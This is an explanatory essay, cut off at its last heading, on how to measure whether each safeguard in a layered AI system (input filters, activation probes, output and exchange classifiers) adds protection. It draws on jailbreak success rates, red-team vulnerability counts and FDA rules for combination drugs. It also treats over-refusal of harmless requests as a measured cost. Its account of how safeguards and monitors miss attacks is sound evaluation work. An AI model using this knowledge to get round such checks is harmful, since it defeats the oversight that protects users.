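# Whether Each Part of a Safeguarded AI System Must Improve on the System Without It

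## What is a bundled AI system, and what can it be compared with?

A bundled AI system is a trained language model together with the parts a developer has put around it: filters on what users send, standing instructions, search and other tools, monitors on the model's computation, and classifiers that check the answer. Commercial chat assistants and agents are usually bundled systems. A component is any part that the developer can switch off or replace. A layer, also called a safeguard, is a component meant to prevent or detect harm. Developers use several layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

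A bundled AI system can do far better than the bare model even if one of its layers contributes nothing or only hinders ordinary users. Identifying such layers requires some knowledge of what each component does, a set of measures, and a choice of what to compare the bundle with. Most of the confusion comes from the choice of comparison.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a shop's AI assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and whether a certain brand has a warning on its label. The question is harmless, but it contains the kind of words that trigger safety filters.

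The user's request first goes through the input filter, usually a classifier that scores how likely the request is to be harmful. The filter blocks any request that scores above a set threshold. This threshold is the filter's operating point, and lowering it blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The filter has only the request to work from, which is a serious limitation. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a classifier called Jev in front of a small open model and blocked everything that scored 0.5 or more, including the question "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59.

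The next part is the system prompt, a text that the developer writes and the software places ahead of the user's message. The developer might use it to tell the model to discuss only the shop's products and to decline certain subjects. A system prompt can have an effect only through the model, whose output depends on all the text it receives. The prompt does not detect or block anything itself.

The base model then takes in the system prompt and the conversation, and it can answer, refuse or request a tool. Its tendency to refuse comes from training and is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so testers can't simply switch it off as they would a filter. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists training as the first of six stages at which a defence can act; the others are input guards, changes to the prompt, interventions during generation, revision of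 the output, and output guards. For a company that builds on a finished model, though, "the model alone" already includes refusal training.

An activation probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful from values the model computes as it runs. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) produces thousands of these values, called activations, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. In the system they built for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a high probe score sends the exchange to a larger classifier rather than blocking it directly, and the final score is a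 weighted mix of the two. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. OpenAI monitors tool-using runs in a similar way, with activation classifiers at every token backed by automated investigators that use more compute. Google has also added probes to live Gemini deployments, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

To check the label, the model needs a web search, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that outside software carries out. The search tool is a component but not a layer, because its purpose is to improve the answer. It adds two more places to check. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four such points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. A check on the tool call receives the action and the data that the agent proposes to send, and can stop the action before it happens. A check on the tool response receives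 what the tool returned, which may be a stranger's web page that never passed through the input filter. Coverage at one point does not extend to the others. For example, Foundry does not scan tool calls for violence if an agent's controls cover violence only at input and output.

Last, an output classifier checks the draft answer and can withhold it, or cut it off partway if the classifier runs during generation. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a configuration in which requests with middling scores went through to the model and Jev then checked the reply. The reply to "What is suicide?" scored 0.03 and reached the user. However, this check received only the reply, and some replies look harmless only when read without the question. To catch such replies, Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. Paid testers found 0.00885 serious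 vulnerabilities in it per thousand attempts, compared with 0.01871 for the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. These rates are based on only 2 and 13 vulnerabilities, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the pair.

Some layers act only after the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, lists offline abuse detection alongside trained refusals and system-level classifiers.

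### What to measure

Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed. The term covers several quantities, and Luo and Han set out the main ones. For a set of harmful goals *D* and *N* attempts at each goal, the average rate is the number of successes divided by |*D*| × *N*. The top-*N* rate is the share of goals for which at least one of the *N* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the average rate is 10% and the top-10 rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

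Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail on this point. They draw a parallel with a drug trial, where no one would accept a new treatment as better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the three-year rate under the old one. Two attack success rates are comparable when they estimate the same kind of quantity and the instrument measures it. In practice, this means the same harmful goals, the same number of attempts, and a sufficiently accurate judge of success. It is easy to misjudge success. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a harmful prompt as answered if the response contained none of 14 refusal phrases and no layer had blocked it. One of them read 40 such responses from the unprotected model and found that 6 were safe. Their test also used plain harmful prompts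 that nobody adapted to the defence. It was therefore milder than a determined attack, and they report an answer rate rather than an attack success rate.

False refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that get no answer. It depends mostly on which harmless requests are tested. On XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's input filter raised the rate from 1.2% to 10.8%. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic. Nobody can rank the two safeguards by these figures, because ordinary users rarely send requests like those in XSTest.

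Added computation is the extra calculation a component needs, and delay is the extra time the user waits. A component can add computation without adding delay. According to the documentation of TrueFoundry, a vendor of software for managing AI traffic, its input checks run in parallel with the model, so they need not hold up the answer. Its output checks can start only once the model has finished, and a check before a tool call delays that call by the check's full duration.

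All of these measures have to appear together, because a developer can nearly always improve one by giving up another. A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it also refuses every harmless request. Real results show milder versions of this tradeoff. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's plain input filter let through 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of harmless ones, while their tiered version, which adds an output check, let through 5.6% and refused 4.0%. Neither is better on both measures, so which one looks better depends on which measure is reported. Cunningham and colleagues report the measures together. Their production system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four they tested and adds only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest one, but it refuses 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for their earlier two-stage design. Someone who cared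 mostly about refusals might prefer the earlier design. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), likewise proposes judging each guardrail on security, efficiency and utility together.

### Four comparisons

A hypothetical bundle illustrates the choice of comparison. It has a base model, classifier A and filter B, and someone has tested every combination on the same attacks and harmless requests.

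| Configuration | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.70 | 1% |
| Base model with A | 0.10 | 2% |
| Base model with B | 0.40 | 5% |
| Base model with A and B | 0.10 | 6% |

The null baseline is the system with none of the added components, usually the base model alone. Comparing the bundle with this baseline shows whether it protects better than no added protection. Here it clearly does, since attack success falls by 60 points while false refusals rise by 5 points. Developers often publish this comparison, and it is useful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of its classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. But the figure measures the effect of the whole bundle, so a component that contributes nothing can go unnoticed.

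A layer's own detection score is a poor substitute even for this comparison, because the base model refuses many harmful requests unaided. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave Google's Gemma-4-31B 647 harmful requests eight times each, and it answered only 60 of them even once. Flagging the other 587 would add nothing, because the model already refused them. When Karne reworded the requests to be less explicit, the model answered 340, and a monitor called Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the full set. It flagged 55% of the requests the model refused and 26% of those it answered, and only the second figure matters to a comparison with the null baseline.

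The strongest single component is the one that gives the best result when used alone with the base model. Comparing the bundle with it shows whether the combination is worth having or one good layer would do. In the table, the strongest component is A. The bundle has the same attack success rate as A alone and three times the false refusals, so A alone is the better product on these measures. Real cases need more care, because which component is strongest depends on the measure. Also, a pair of layers, each at its own threshold, will usually refuse more harmless requests than either would alone, so a fair test adjusts the single layer's threshold until it refuses as many harmless requests as the pair.

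Ablation means removing one component from the full system and measuring what changes. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, borrowed the term in the 1970s from biology, where it means the removal of tissue. Ablation measures a layer's marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the layers already in place. In the invented bundle, removing A raises attack success from 0.10 to 0.40. Removing B leaves attack success at 0.10 and lowers false refusals from 6% to 2%. Adding B to A therefore causes 400 more false refusals per 10,000 harmless requests without reducing attack success.

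How can B add nothing when it takes 30 points off the attack success rate by itself? Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that face the same inputs. The gain from a second layer is

*p*₁ × (1 − Pr[second fails | first fails]),

where *p*₁ is the rate at which attacks get past the first. For A followed by B the gain is zero, so the conditional probability must be 1: every attack that gets past A gets past B as well. B does stop attacks, but only ones that A stops too. Had the two layers' misses been unrelated, B would have let through the same four-sevenths of A's misses that it lets through of the base model's, and the pair would have reached about 0.06.

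When a bundle has only two layers, A and B, removing B is the same as testing A alone. In a bundle of five, these are different tests, and a layer that seems essential when added to the bare model may seem to add nothing to the other four. When layers interact, removing one at a time can also miss much of their effect, so researchers sometimes test sets of combinations.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiered system is a real system similar to the invented bundle. Compared with the null baseline, it reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 5.6%. They then calculated from their recorded outcomes that, with the output check disabled, the system would have answered 6.5% of harmful prompts, and false refusals would have been 1.6% instead of 4.0%. The check had blocked 13 responses, 7 to harmful prompts and 6 to harmless ones. It therefore reduced answers to harmful prompts by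 about one percentage point and increased false refusals by 2.4 points. With one very small model and 13 blocked responses, we can learn little from this about output checks in general, but it shows that nearly all of a 68-point gain can come from the other parts.

An ablation is informative only if nothing else changes. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a test of defences for the stored memory of AI agents, changed only the defence and kept the model, retrieval, prompt, questions and judge the same. But when the experimenters stacked all four defences, the wrapping cut one component off from the memory store, and that component failed on every question. They noticed because it crashed, but a fault that didn't cause a crash could have been mistaken for a harmful effect of layering the defences.

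The last comparison is with the previous deployed version, and it shows whether the update leaves people better or worse off than they were last month. The result depends as much on what was deployed before as on the bundle. If last month's product was the base model with B, the new bundle cuts attack success from 0.40 to 0.10 and raises false refusals by one point, so the release succeeds with B still in it. The same bundle is clearly worse than last month's product if that product was the base model with A.

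Comparisons between versions also tend to involve several changes at once or use a baseline that varies. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare one layer, the model's own refusals. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, whose published rate was 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% on their own build of the older design, which would make the drop about a third.

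### "Safe enough" and "this layer helps"

The table shows why these two claims should be kept separate, though people often confuse them. "The system is safe enough" means that the whole bundle meets a limit that depends on the stakes. If the limit is an attack success rate of 0.15, the hypothetical bundle passes even though B adds nothing. If the limit is 0.05, the bundle fails even though A clearly helps a great deal. "This layer helps" means that the system is better with the layer than without it, which can be true even if the bundle is too unsafe for anyone to release.

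OpenAI made the first kind of claim about Astra when it wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Supporting that claim requires attacks on the finished system, at the thresholds that will be in force, by people who adapt to what they find. It then requires a judgement about how much harm the attacks that still succeed could do. A with-and-without test is not strictly necessary. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, run on the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer. They are good evidence that the new model refuses more reliably than the old one, but they cannot establish how safe the full product is, or how much the classifiers around the model add to that safety.

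Adding up layer-by-layer evidence for the second claim does not reliably establish the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried this on a stack of seven safeguards. Wherever their data could settle the matter, the attack success rate they computed from the separate layers was lower than the one they measured on the assembled stack. The computed false refusal rate was 0.60, while the measured rate was 0.83. A measurement of the whole bundle doesn't show what each layer contributes either. An attack success rate of 0.10 for the invented bundle is equally consistent with B providing half the protection and with B providing none. An ablation can settle how much B contributes, but not whether to remove it, since a developer might want a backup in case A fails.

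## What does drug regulation require of each ingredient in a combination?

In 1962 Congress required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find out whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, because until then the agency had approved drugs for safety alone. The review covered more than 3,400 products, according to the agency's account in the Federal Register (2015), and a significant number of the drugs were fixed combinations, which put several drugs in one pill. Such a pill can work well because of a single ingredient while the others add only side effects. The FDA addressed this problem in 1971 with a rule that is now section 300.50 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 300.50).

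The FDA rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans*, lets a manufacturer put two or more drugs in one dosage form when "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects". The doses must also make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need the drugs together. A good result for the whole pill is therefore not enough. The FDA reasons that any added ingredient brings some risk, which only an added benefit in safety or effectiveness can justify. A filter in an AI system raises the same issue if it refuses some harmless requests, namely whether its benefit justifies those refusals.

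The evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on what the ingredients are for. In 2015 the FDA proposed a longer version of the rule that spelled this out. The agency invited further comments in *Fixed-Combination and Co-Packaged Drugs* (2016), but the new version has not become law. In August 2026 Lexaris' copy of the regulations, *21 CFR Part 300*, still had only the old section under combination drugs. The FDA described the proposal as consistent with its long-standing policy, so it is still a good guide to how the agency reads the rule.

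If drugs A and B both act on the same symptom, such as pain, the combination has to work better than either drug alone at its therapeutic dose. Companies usually show this with a factorial study, in which some patients get A, some get B and some get both. A cold remedy that combines a fever reducer, a cough suppressant and a decongestant generally doesn't need a factorial study. Evidence that each drug works and doesn't interfere with the others is likely to be enough. In an AI bundle, two filters against the same attacks are like two painkillers, while a filter and a search tool are more like the cold remedy.

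The FDA is warier of combining two drugs that treat the same symptom by the same mechanism. Manufacturers should not ordinarily do this unless the combination has some advantage over either drug alone, and using half a dose of each is not an advantage in itself. A similar objection would apply to two classifiers trained on the same examples.

### Ingredients added for safety

In two special cases, the regulation allows a manufacturer to add a component to enhance the safety or effectiveness of the principal active component, or to minimise the potential for its abuse. AI safeguards fit these cases better than any other part of the rule, because the model is the principal component of an AI product and a filter is added to make the model safer or harder to misuse.

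A component added under one of the special cases must still make a contribution, though of a different kind. The wording of these cases describes why a manufacturer adds a component, not what the component achieves, but the regulation calls them special cases "of this general rule", and the general rule requires a contribution. In the 2015 proposal, the FDA wrote that a manufacturer would usually need a clinical trial comparing the combination with the disease-active ingredient alone, and that the trial would have to establish enhanced safety or effectiveness. Earlier proof that the main drug works would not remove that need.

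One of the FDA's examples is pyridoxine, which reduces the toxicity of the tuberculosis drug isoniazid. The trial would compare isoniazid plus pyridoxine with isoniazid alone and look for less toxicity, since pyridoxine doesn't have to cure tuberculosis. An arm with pyridoxine alone would be pointless because it would leave the disease untreated. For an AI product with one safeguard, the equivalent trial compares the product with the null baseline. If two safeguards protect against the same attacks, the tester also has to compare the base model with both safeguards against the base model with each one alone.

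Abuse-deterrent opioids are an even closer parallel. Some contain an antagonist, a drug that blocks the opioid's effect, to deter tampering. Because the antagonist isn't meant to relieve pain, the manufacturer has to study what happens after tampering. A trial in ordinary pain patients would find that the antagonist adds nothing to pain relief. Similarly, a test of a safeguard has to include deliberate misuse, because ordinary traffic mostly shows the safeguard's drawbacks.

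A combination must also be meant for patients who need the drugs together. Arthrotec, for example, combines diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, with misoprostol, which protects the stomach. It is for arthritis patients at high risk of ulcers from such painkillers. Patients at low risk would get little benefit from the misoprostol. A developer could likewise limit a strict filter to the subjects or accounts where serious misuse is likely.

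### The draft guidance on cancer drugs

Cancer is often treated with combinations of drugs, and companies increasingly develop those drugs together from the start, which can leave little evidence about each drug alone. FDA's *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) describes how to test such combinations when the drugs are new or approved only for other uses. It does not cover the more familiar case of adding a new drug to an approved treatment for the same disease. The document has no legal force, and the FDA's web page still labelled it a draft in late July 2026.

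The FDA's preferred trial randomly assigns patients to four arms: A and B together, A alone, B alone, and standard care (if that is not already A or B). Comparing the combination with standard care shows whether it improves on what patients would otherwise get, and comparing it with A alone and B alone shows whether each drug contributes. Standard care is usually a treatment itself, so it is closer to the previous deployed version of an AI product than to the null baseline.

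If one drug, B, is inactive by itself, the FDA accepts that three arms may be enough: A and B together, A alone, and standard care. Friends of Cancer Research's *Assessing Contribution of Effect (COE) in Oncology Combination Therapies* (2025), a white paper from a working group of companies, academics, officials and patient advocates, points out that companies often test A and the combination each against standard care, but do not formally test the combination against A. This is a weakness because both could beat standard care even if B did nothing.

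Companies can also start with every arm and drop those that look futile partway through. This adaptive design needs fewer patients and keeps fewer of them on weak treatments. The FDA wants the company to set the rules for dropping arms in advance and to account for their effect on false positives and on the trial's ability to detect a real benefit. According to the white paper, a company that drops a single-drug arm too early may not have enough data to show what each drug contributes.

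A trial can finish sooner if it measures how often tumours shrink instead of how long patients live, and the FDA allows trials to use this measure to show what each drug contributes to a combination. But it warns that a drug that does better on this measure might not extend survival, and might even shorten it.

Sometimes a company can use outside data, from an earlier trial or from patient records, in place of a single-drug arm. This is easier to justify when there is a strong biological reason for the combination, the disease follows a highly predictable course, other evidence shows that the single drug does less than the combination, and the expected benefit is large. The FDA asks for data on individual patients and generally treats published averages as useful only for forming hypotheses. The outside patients should be comparable to those in the trial, with similar measurements taken on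 similar schedules. Researchers should be able to select them without knowing their outcomes, and should write the analysis plan beforehand. If the outside data for drug A came from sicker patients, A would seem less effective than it is, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to drug B.

### What commenters objected to

*Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft guidance drew more than a dozen comments. Patient and research groups mostly accepted that each drug should contribute, but argued about when a company may leave out a trial arm.

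The American Association for Cancer Research complained in its letter (AACR 2025) that factorial trials often need more patients than a rare cancer can supply. It asked the FDA to say which comparisons must have enough patients for a reliable answer, and whether a company may assign three patients to the combination for every one in each other arm. It also cited CheckMate 227, a large lung cancer trial, as evidence that a partly factorial design can work well when feasible.

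The ethical objection to a single-drug arm is that its patients may get a treatment their doctors expect to be worse. The LUNGevity Foundation (2025), a lung cancer charity, gave the example of a company that wants to test a new agent together with an immune drug in patients whose cancer has stopped responding to another immune drug of the same kind. Switching immune drugs is unlikely to help by itself, so the charity would rather use data from outside the trial than assign patients to receive only the second immune drug. This argument is persuasive where good evidence on the single drug already exists, but less so if the only evidence is that the combination beats standard care, because that result can't show whether both drugs are necessary.

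The 2015 proposal would have let the FDA waive the requirement in such cases if there was a reasonable rationale for the combination and the necessary studies would be infeasible, medically unreasonable or unethical. The FDA expected to do this for traditional remedies made from many plants, for example. The manufacturer would still have had to show that the whole product was safe and effective. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, a developer with such a waiver would have to show "safe enough" but not "this layer helps".

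The LUNGevity Foundation commented that the draft does not define "large" or "modest" treatment effects, and asked when the FDA would require formal statistical comparisons. AACR wanted the FDA to consider toxicity when judging what a drug contributes, since the draft covers effectiveness and leaves safety and dosing to other guidance. It cited veliparib. Doctors had to cut its dose by 75–90% when they combined it with another cancer drug, because patients could not tolerate more. A drug that helps at full dose may contribute much less at the dose the combination permits. Similarly, each classifier in a layered system may contribute less if the developer has to loosen it to limit the system's total false refusals.

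### The min test

The min test, which Laska and Meisner published in 1989, is a statistical test of the requirement that a combination beat both A and B. It compares the combination with each ingredient at the full significance level, and the combination passes only if it is significantly better in both comparisons. The name comes from an equivalent procedure, in which one calculates both test statistics and checks whether the smaller one is large enough.

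Take invented attack success rates of 0.10 with safeguard A, 0.12 with safeguard B and 0.06 with both, from *n* independent attempts in each arm. The statistic for the comparison with A is

*z* = (0.10 − 0.06) / √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / *n*),

where 0.08 is the average of the two rates and 0.92 is 1 minus that average. The top line is the improvement. The bottom line is the typical size of a chance difference between two arms with the same true rate. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires *z* to exceed 1.645.

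| Comparison | Improvement | *z* with 1,000 attempts per arm | *z* with 200 attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against A | 0.04 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Both against B | 0.06 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The pair passes with 1,000 attempts per arm but fails with 200, even though the measured rates are identical, because the smaller test doesn't clearly show that the pair beats A. In that test, 20 attacks got past A and 12 got past the pair, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The pair fails because the tester has too little data, which doesn't mean that B adds nothing.

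When one success is enough for a claim, researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false success. The min test doesn't need this correction because the pair must beat both A and B. Suppose B is useless, so the pair's true rate is the same as A's. The pair can pass only if it looks significantly better than A by luck, which happens about 5% of the time. Requiring it to beat B as well can only lower that chance. If A, B and the pair all have the same true rate, the pair has to beat both by luck, which happens just over 1% of the time.

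Friends of Cancer Research says that comparing all four arms requires more patients and a correction for multiple comparisons. These comparisons include separate questions, such as whether A alone beats standard care, so a company that wants to claim whichever result succeeds has several chances of a false positive.

Requiring the pair to beat both A and B lowers the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement. If the invented rates are the true ones, a test with 200 attempts per arm has about a 43% chance of showing that the pair beats A, a 68% chance of showing that it beats B, and only about a 34% chance of showing both. The tester would need roughly 600 attempts per arm to raise that last figure to 80%, the minimum that the FDA's 2015 proposal recommends for the trial as a whole. The proposal approximates overall power by multiplying the power of the separate comparisons.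 Two comparisons with 90% power each give 81% overall, and the five needed for a five-ingredient product give about 59%. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the comparisons share an arm and tend to succeed or fail together.

Passing the min test also doesn't show that the benefit is large. With enough attempts in the test, a pair could pass by cutting attack success from 0.100 to 0.099. The regulation requires a contribution but sets no minimum size, and a test of attack success alone doesn't measure false refusals. A developer would have to set a minimum worthwhile gain and a limit on refusals separately.

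### How far the analogy holds

Most of the reasons for leaving out an arm in a drug trial don't apply to software. Nobody goes without treatment when a developer switches off a filter on a test system, and test requests are not scarce in the way that patients with a rare cancer are. The developer can also send the same requests to the model with A, with B and with both, which usually makes the comparison more precise. (The formula above is for independent attempts, so the tester would need a version for matched ones.)

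Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem for the analogy. A tumour can become resistant to a drug, but attackers can study a safeguard and plan a way round it. The nearest medical case is infection. The FDA accepts in the Federal Register that a trial may be unable to compare an antiviral combination with its single drugs if the virus quickly becomes resistant to a drug given alone. A short trial might find little difference between one drug and two, because the second drug's benefit comes later. Similarly, a second safeguard might add nothing against a fixed list of attacks but help a great deal once people have learned to get past the first. A safeguard might also pass a test on the fixed list but be useless a month later.

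A fair trial therefore needs attackers who have had time to work on each arm, and skilled attackers are expensive. An attacker who finds a weakness will also use it again, so the attempts are not independent, and 1,000 of them may provide far less information than the formula assumes.

Comparing strong safeguards takes even more attempts. If the very low vulnerability rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their exchange classifier and the older pair were the true rates, a tester would need about 1.75 million attempts per arm for an 80% chance of confirming that one difference, even if the attempts were independent.

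Models also change, whereas a drug such as isoniazid is the same molecule today as it was in trials decades ago. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a filter that added a lot of protection to the older model may add much less to the newer one. A developer who relies on last year's test of a single layer is like a drug company using data from outside its own trial, because the test involved a different model and different attackers. The FDA prefers outside trials that overlap in time with the new one, since older data can introduce additional biases.

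Pfizer asked the FDA whether a new drug still needs a randomised trial if another drug of the same class has already shown its contribution to the combination. Developers face a similar question each time they retrain a classifier. They can easily rerun their stored requests, but they also need new attacks, because attackers aimed the stored attacks at the previous version.

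## How is the contribution of one AI component measured?

Newell argued for ablation in a tutorial on speech recognition published in 1975. As *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) summarises his argument, engineers can build every module of a complex system deliberately and still not know how much each one contributes. Ablation, which means removing a module, can show them, provided the system still runs without it. In the 1980s, the builders of a mechanical design program ran 125 experiments on different versions of it because they had no other way to learn how its components interacted.

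Many later researchers skipped this step. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers too often proposed many changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes a single change had produced the whole gain, but readers were led to believe that every change was necessary. Some gains came from none of the proposed changes. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of improvements credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

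Reviewers now routinely ask for ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, between 2023 and 2025 received at least one review mentioning ablations. Of the 230 ablations it collected from 83 conference papers, only 41% removed a component, and the rest modified one.

### Testing one component at a time

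*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, describes three basic patterns: leave-one-out, add-one-in and component swap.

In a leave-one-out test of seven layers, the tester measures the full system on a set of attacks and harmless requests. They then switch off one layer, run the same set again, switch the layer back on and move to the next. This requires testing eight configurations in all, and shows what each layer adds to the other six.

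Switching off one layer can disable another. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a high probe score sends an exchange to a larger classifier. If a tester set the probe's score to zero, no exchange would reach the classifier, so the test would remove both. Researchers who ablate part of a neural network also have to choose what to replace it with. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for understanding such networks, describes setting a component's values to zero, replacing them with their average, and substituting values from other inputs. For the probe, a reasonable substitute might be to send every exchange to the classifier, although that would also change how much computation the system uses.

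An add-one-in test starts from the base model. The tester can try each layer alone, which again takes eight systems, or keep each layer in place while adding the next. Krishnamachari describes the cumulative version, whose results depend on the order in which layers are added. In the invented bundle of classifier A and filter B, attack success is 0.70 with neither, 0.10 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.10 with both. If the tester adds A first, A is credited with a reduction of 60 percentage points and B with none, but if the tester adds B first, each is credited with 30.

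*SoK* tested 13 guardrail configurations, one at a time, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using nine kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against the model alone. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reads the user's prompt, reduced this to 13.5%. A version of Llama Guard that also reads prompts blocked about 30% of the attacks but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, presumably because the model already refused most of those attacks. SmoothLLM, which alters characters in the prompt, raised the success rate to 30.3%.

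Results differ widely between attacks, which these averages don't show. A filter called Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 49% to zero, but an attack spread over several messages still succeeded 91% of the time. Krishnamachari advises against averaging over conditions that matter separately, and kinds of attack are such conditions.

In a component swap, the tester replaces a component with a simpler one, for example by using a list of banned words instead of a trained classifier. Krishnamachari considers this the most rigorous method when a natural substitute exists. It shows whether the more complex component is worth having over the simpler one, which removal alone can't show.

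### Testing combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of components on and off. Each additional component doubles the number of systems, so two layers need 4 systems and seven need 128. In return, the tester learns how the layers interact. For two components, the interaction is

*I* = *Y*(A and B) − *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) + *Y*(neither),

where *Y* is the attack success rate with the components in brackets. In the invented bundle, *I* is 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.40 + 0.70 = 0.30. A and B separately cut attack success by 60 and 30 points, which adds up to 90, but together they cut it by only 60. The interaction is the missing 30 points. A negative interaction would mean that the layers achieve more together than their separate effects add up to.

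A positive interaction doesn't prove that two layers miss the same attacks. If the misses of A and B were unrelated, the pair would have an attack success rate of about 0.06, and *I* would still be about 0.26, because B has fewer attacks left to stop once A is in place. A better measure is the ratio [*Y*(A and B) × *Y*(neither)] / [*Y*(A) × *Y*(B)], which is 1 when the misses are unrelated and 1.75 in the invented bundle.

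Few developers will want to build 128 systems. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset, from which the tester can still estimate the separate effects and some interactions, but certain effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose layers A and B stop exactly the same attacks and layer C does nothing. The tester tries four of the eight combinations and finds attack success rates of 0.10 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone, 0.70 with C alone and 0.10 with all three. The two systems with C average 0.40 and the two without it average 0.10, so C seems to raise attack success by 30 percentage points. This happens because the design can't separate the effect of C from the interaction between A and B.

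Standard designs for seven layers have 8, 16, 32 or 64 systems. The 8-system design has the same weakness as the example, while the 64-system design separates single effects and pairwise interactions as long as interactions among many layers are negligible. Small designs work well when components act more or less separately, which is a risky assumption for layers built to stop the same attacks.

### When removal misleads

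The table shows two invented pairs of layers. In the first pair, either layer alone stops most attacks. In the second, neither layer works alone, as might happen if one only flags exchanges and the other only checks flagged ones.

| | Either layer is enough | Both layers are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no layer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Attack success with one layer | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Attack success with both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
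| Reduction from adding one layer to the base model | 0.60 | 0 |
| Increase from removing one layer from the pair | 0 | 0.60 |
| Interaction | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Shapley value of each layer | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A leave-one-out test gives zero for both layers of the pair in which either is enough. Removing both layers because neither seemed to matter would raise attack success from 0.10 to 0.70. Testing each layer alone fails on the pair in which both are necessary, because it gives zero for both layers.

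The Shapley value avoids a result of zero in either case. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. To calculate it, an evaluator adds the layers in every possible order, records how much each one reduces attack success when it is added, and averages the results for each layer. When either layer is enough, A reduces attack success by 0.60 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. B's value is also 0.30, and the two add up to the total reduction of 0.60.

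For *n* layers, the Shapley value of layer *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *Y*(*S*) − *Y*(*S* with *i*) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other layers, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of layers in it. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in *S* arrive before *i*. The second is the reduction in attack success when *i* joins them. With seven layers there are 5,040 orders, but they involve only the 128 systems of the full factorial. Testers with more components can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. *Unboxing the Black Box* mentions a method called Neuron Shapley, in which Ghorbani and Zou used ablation to identify a network's most important neurons.

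A developer deciding whether to drop A and keep B needs the leave-one-out result, and one deciding whether to drop both needs the attack success rate with neither. Tests of each layer alone help a developer who can use only one layer or must decide which to build first. To choose the best combination to release, a developer needs the attack success rate, false refusals and cost of each combination under consideration. The Shapley value is mainly useful for dividing credit, for instance among the teams that built the layers. It is a poor guide to whether to keep a layer, because every layer in the table scores 0.30 even though the system can do without some of them and not others.

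### Making the comparison fair

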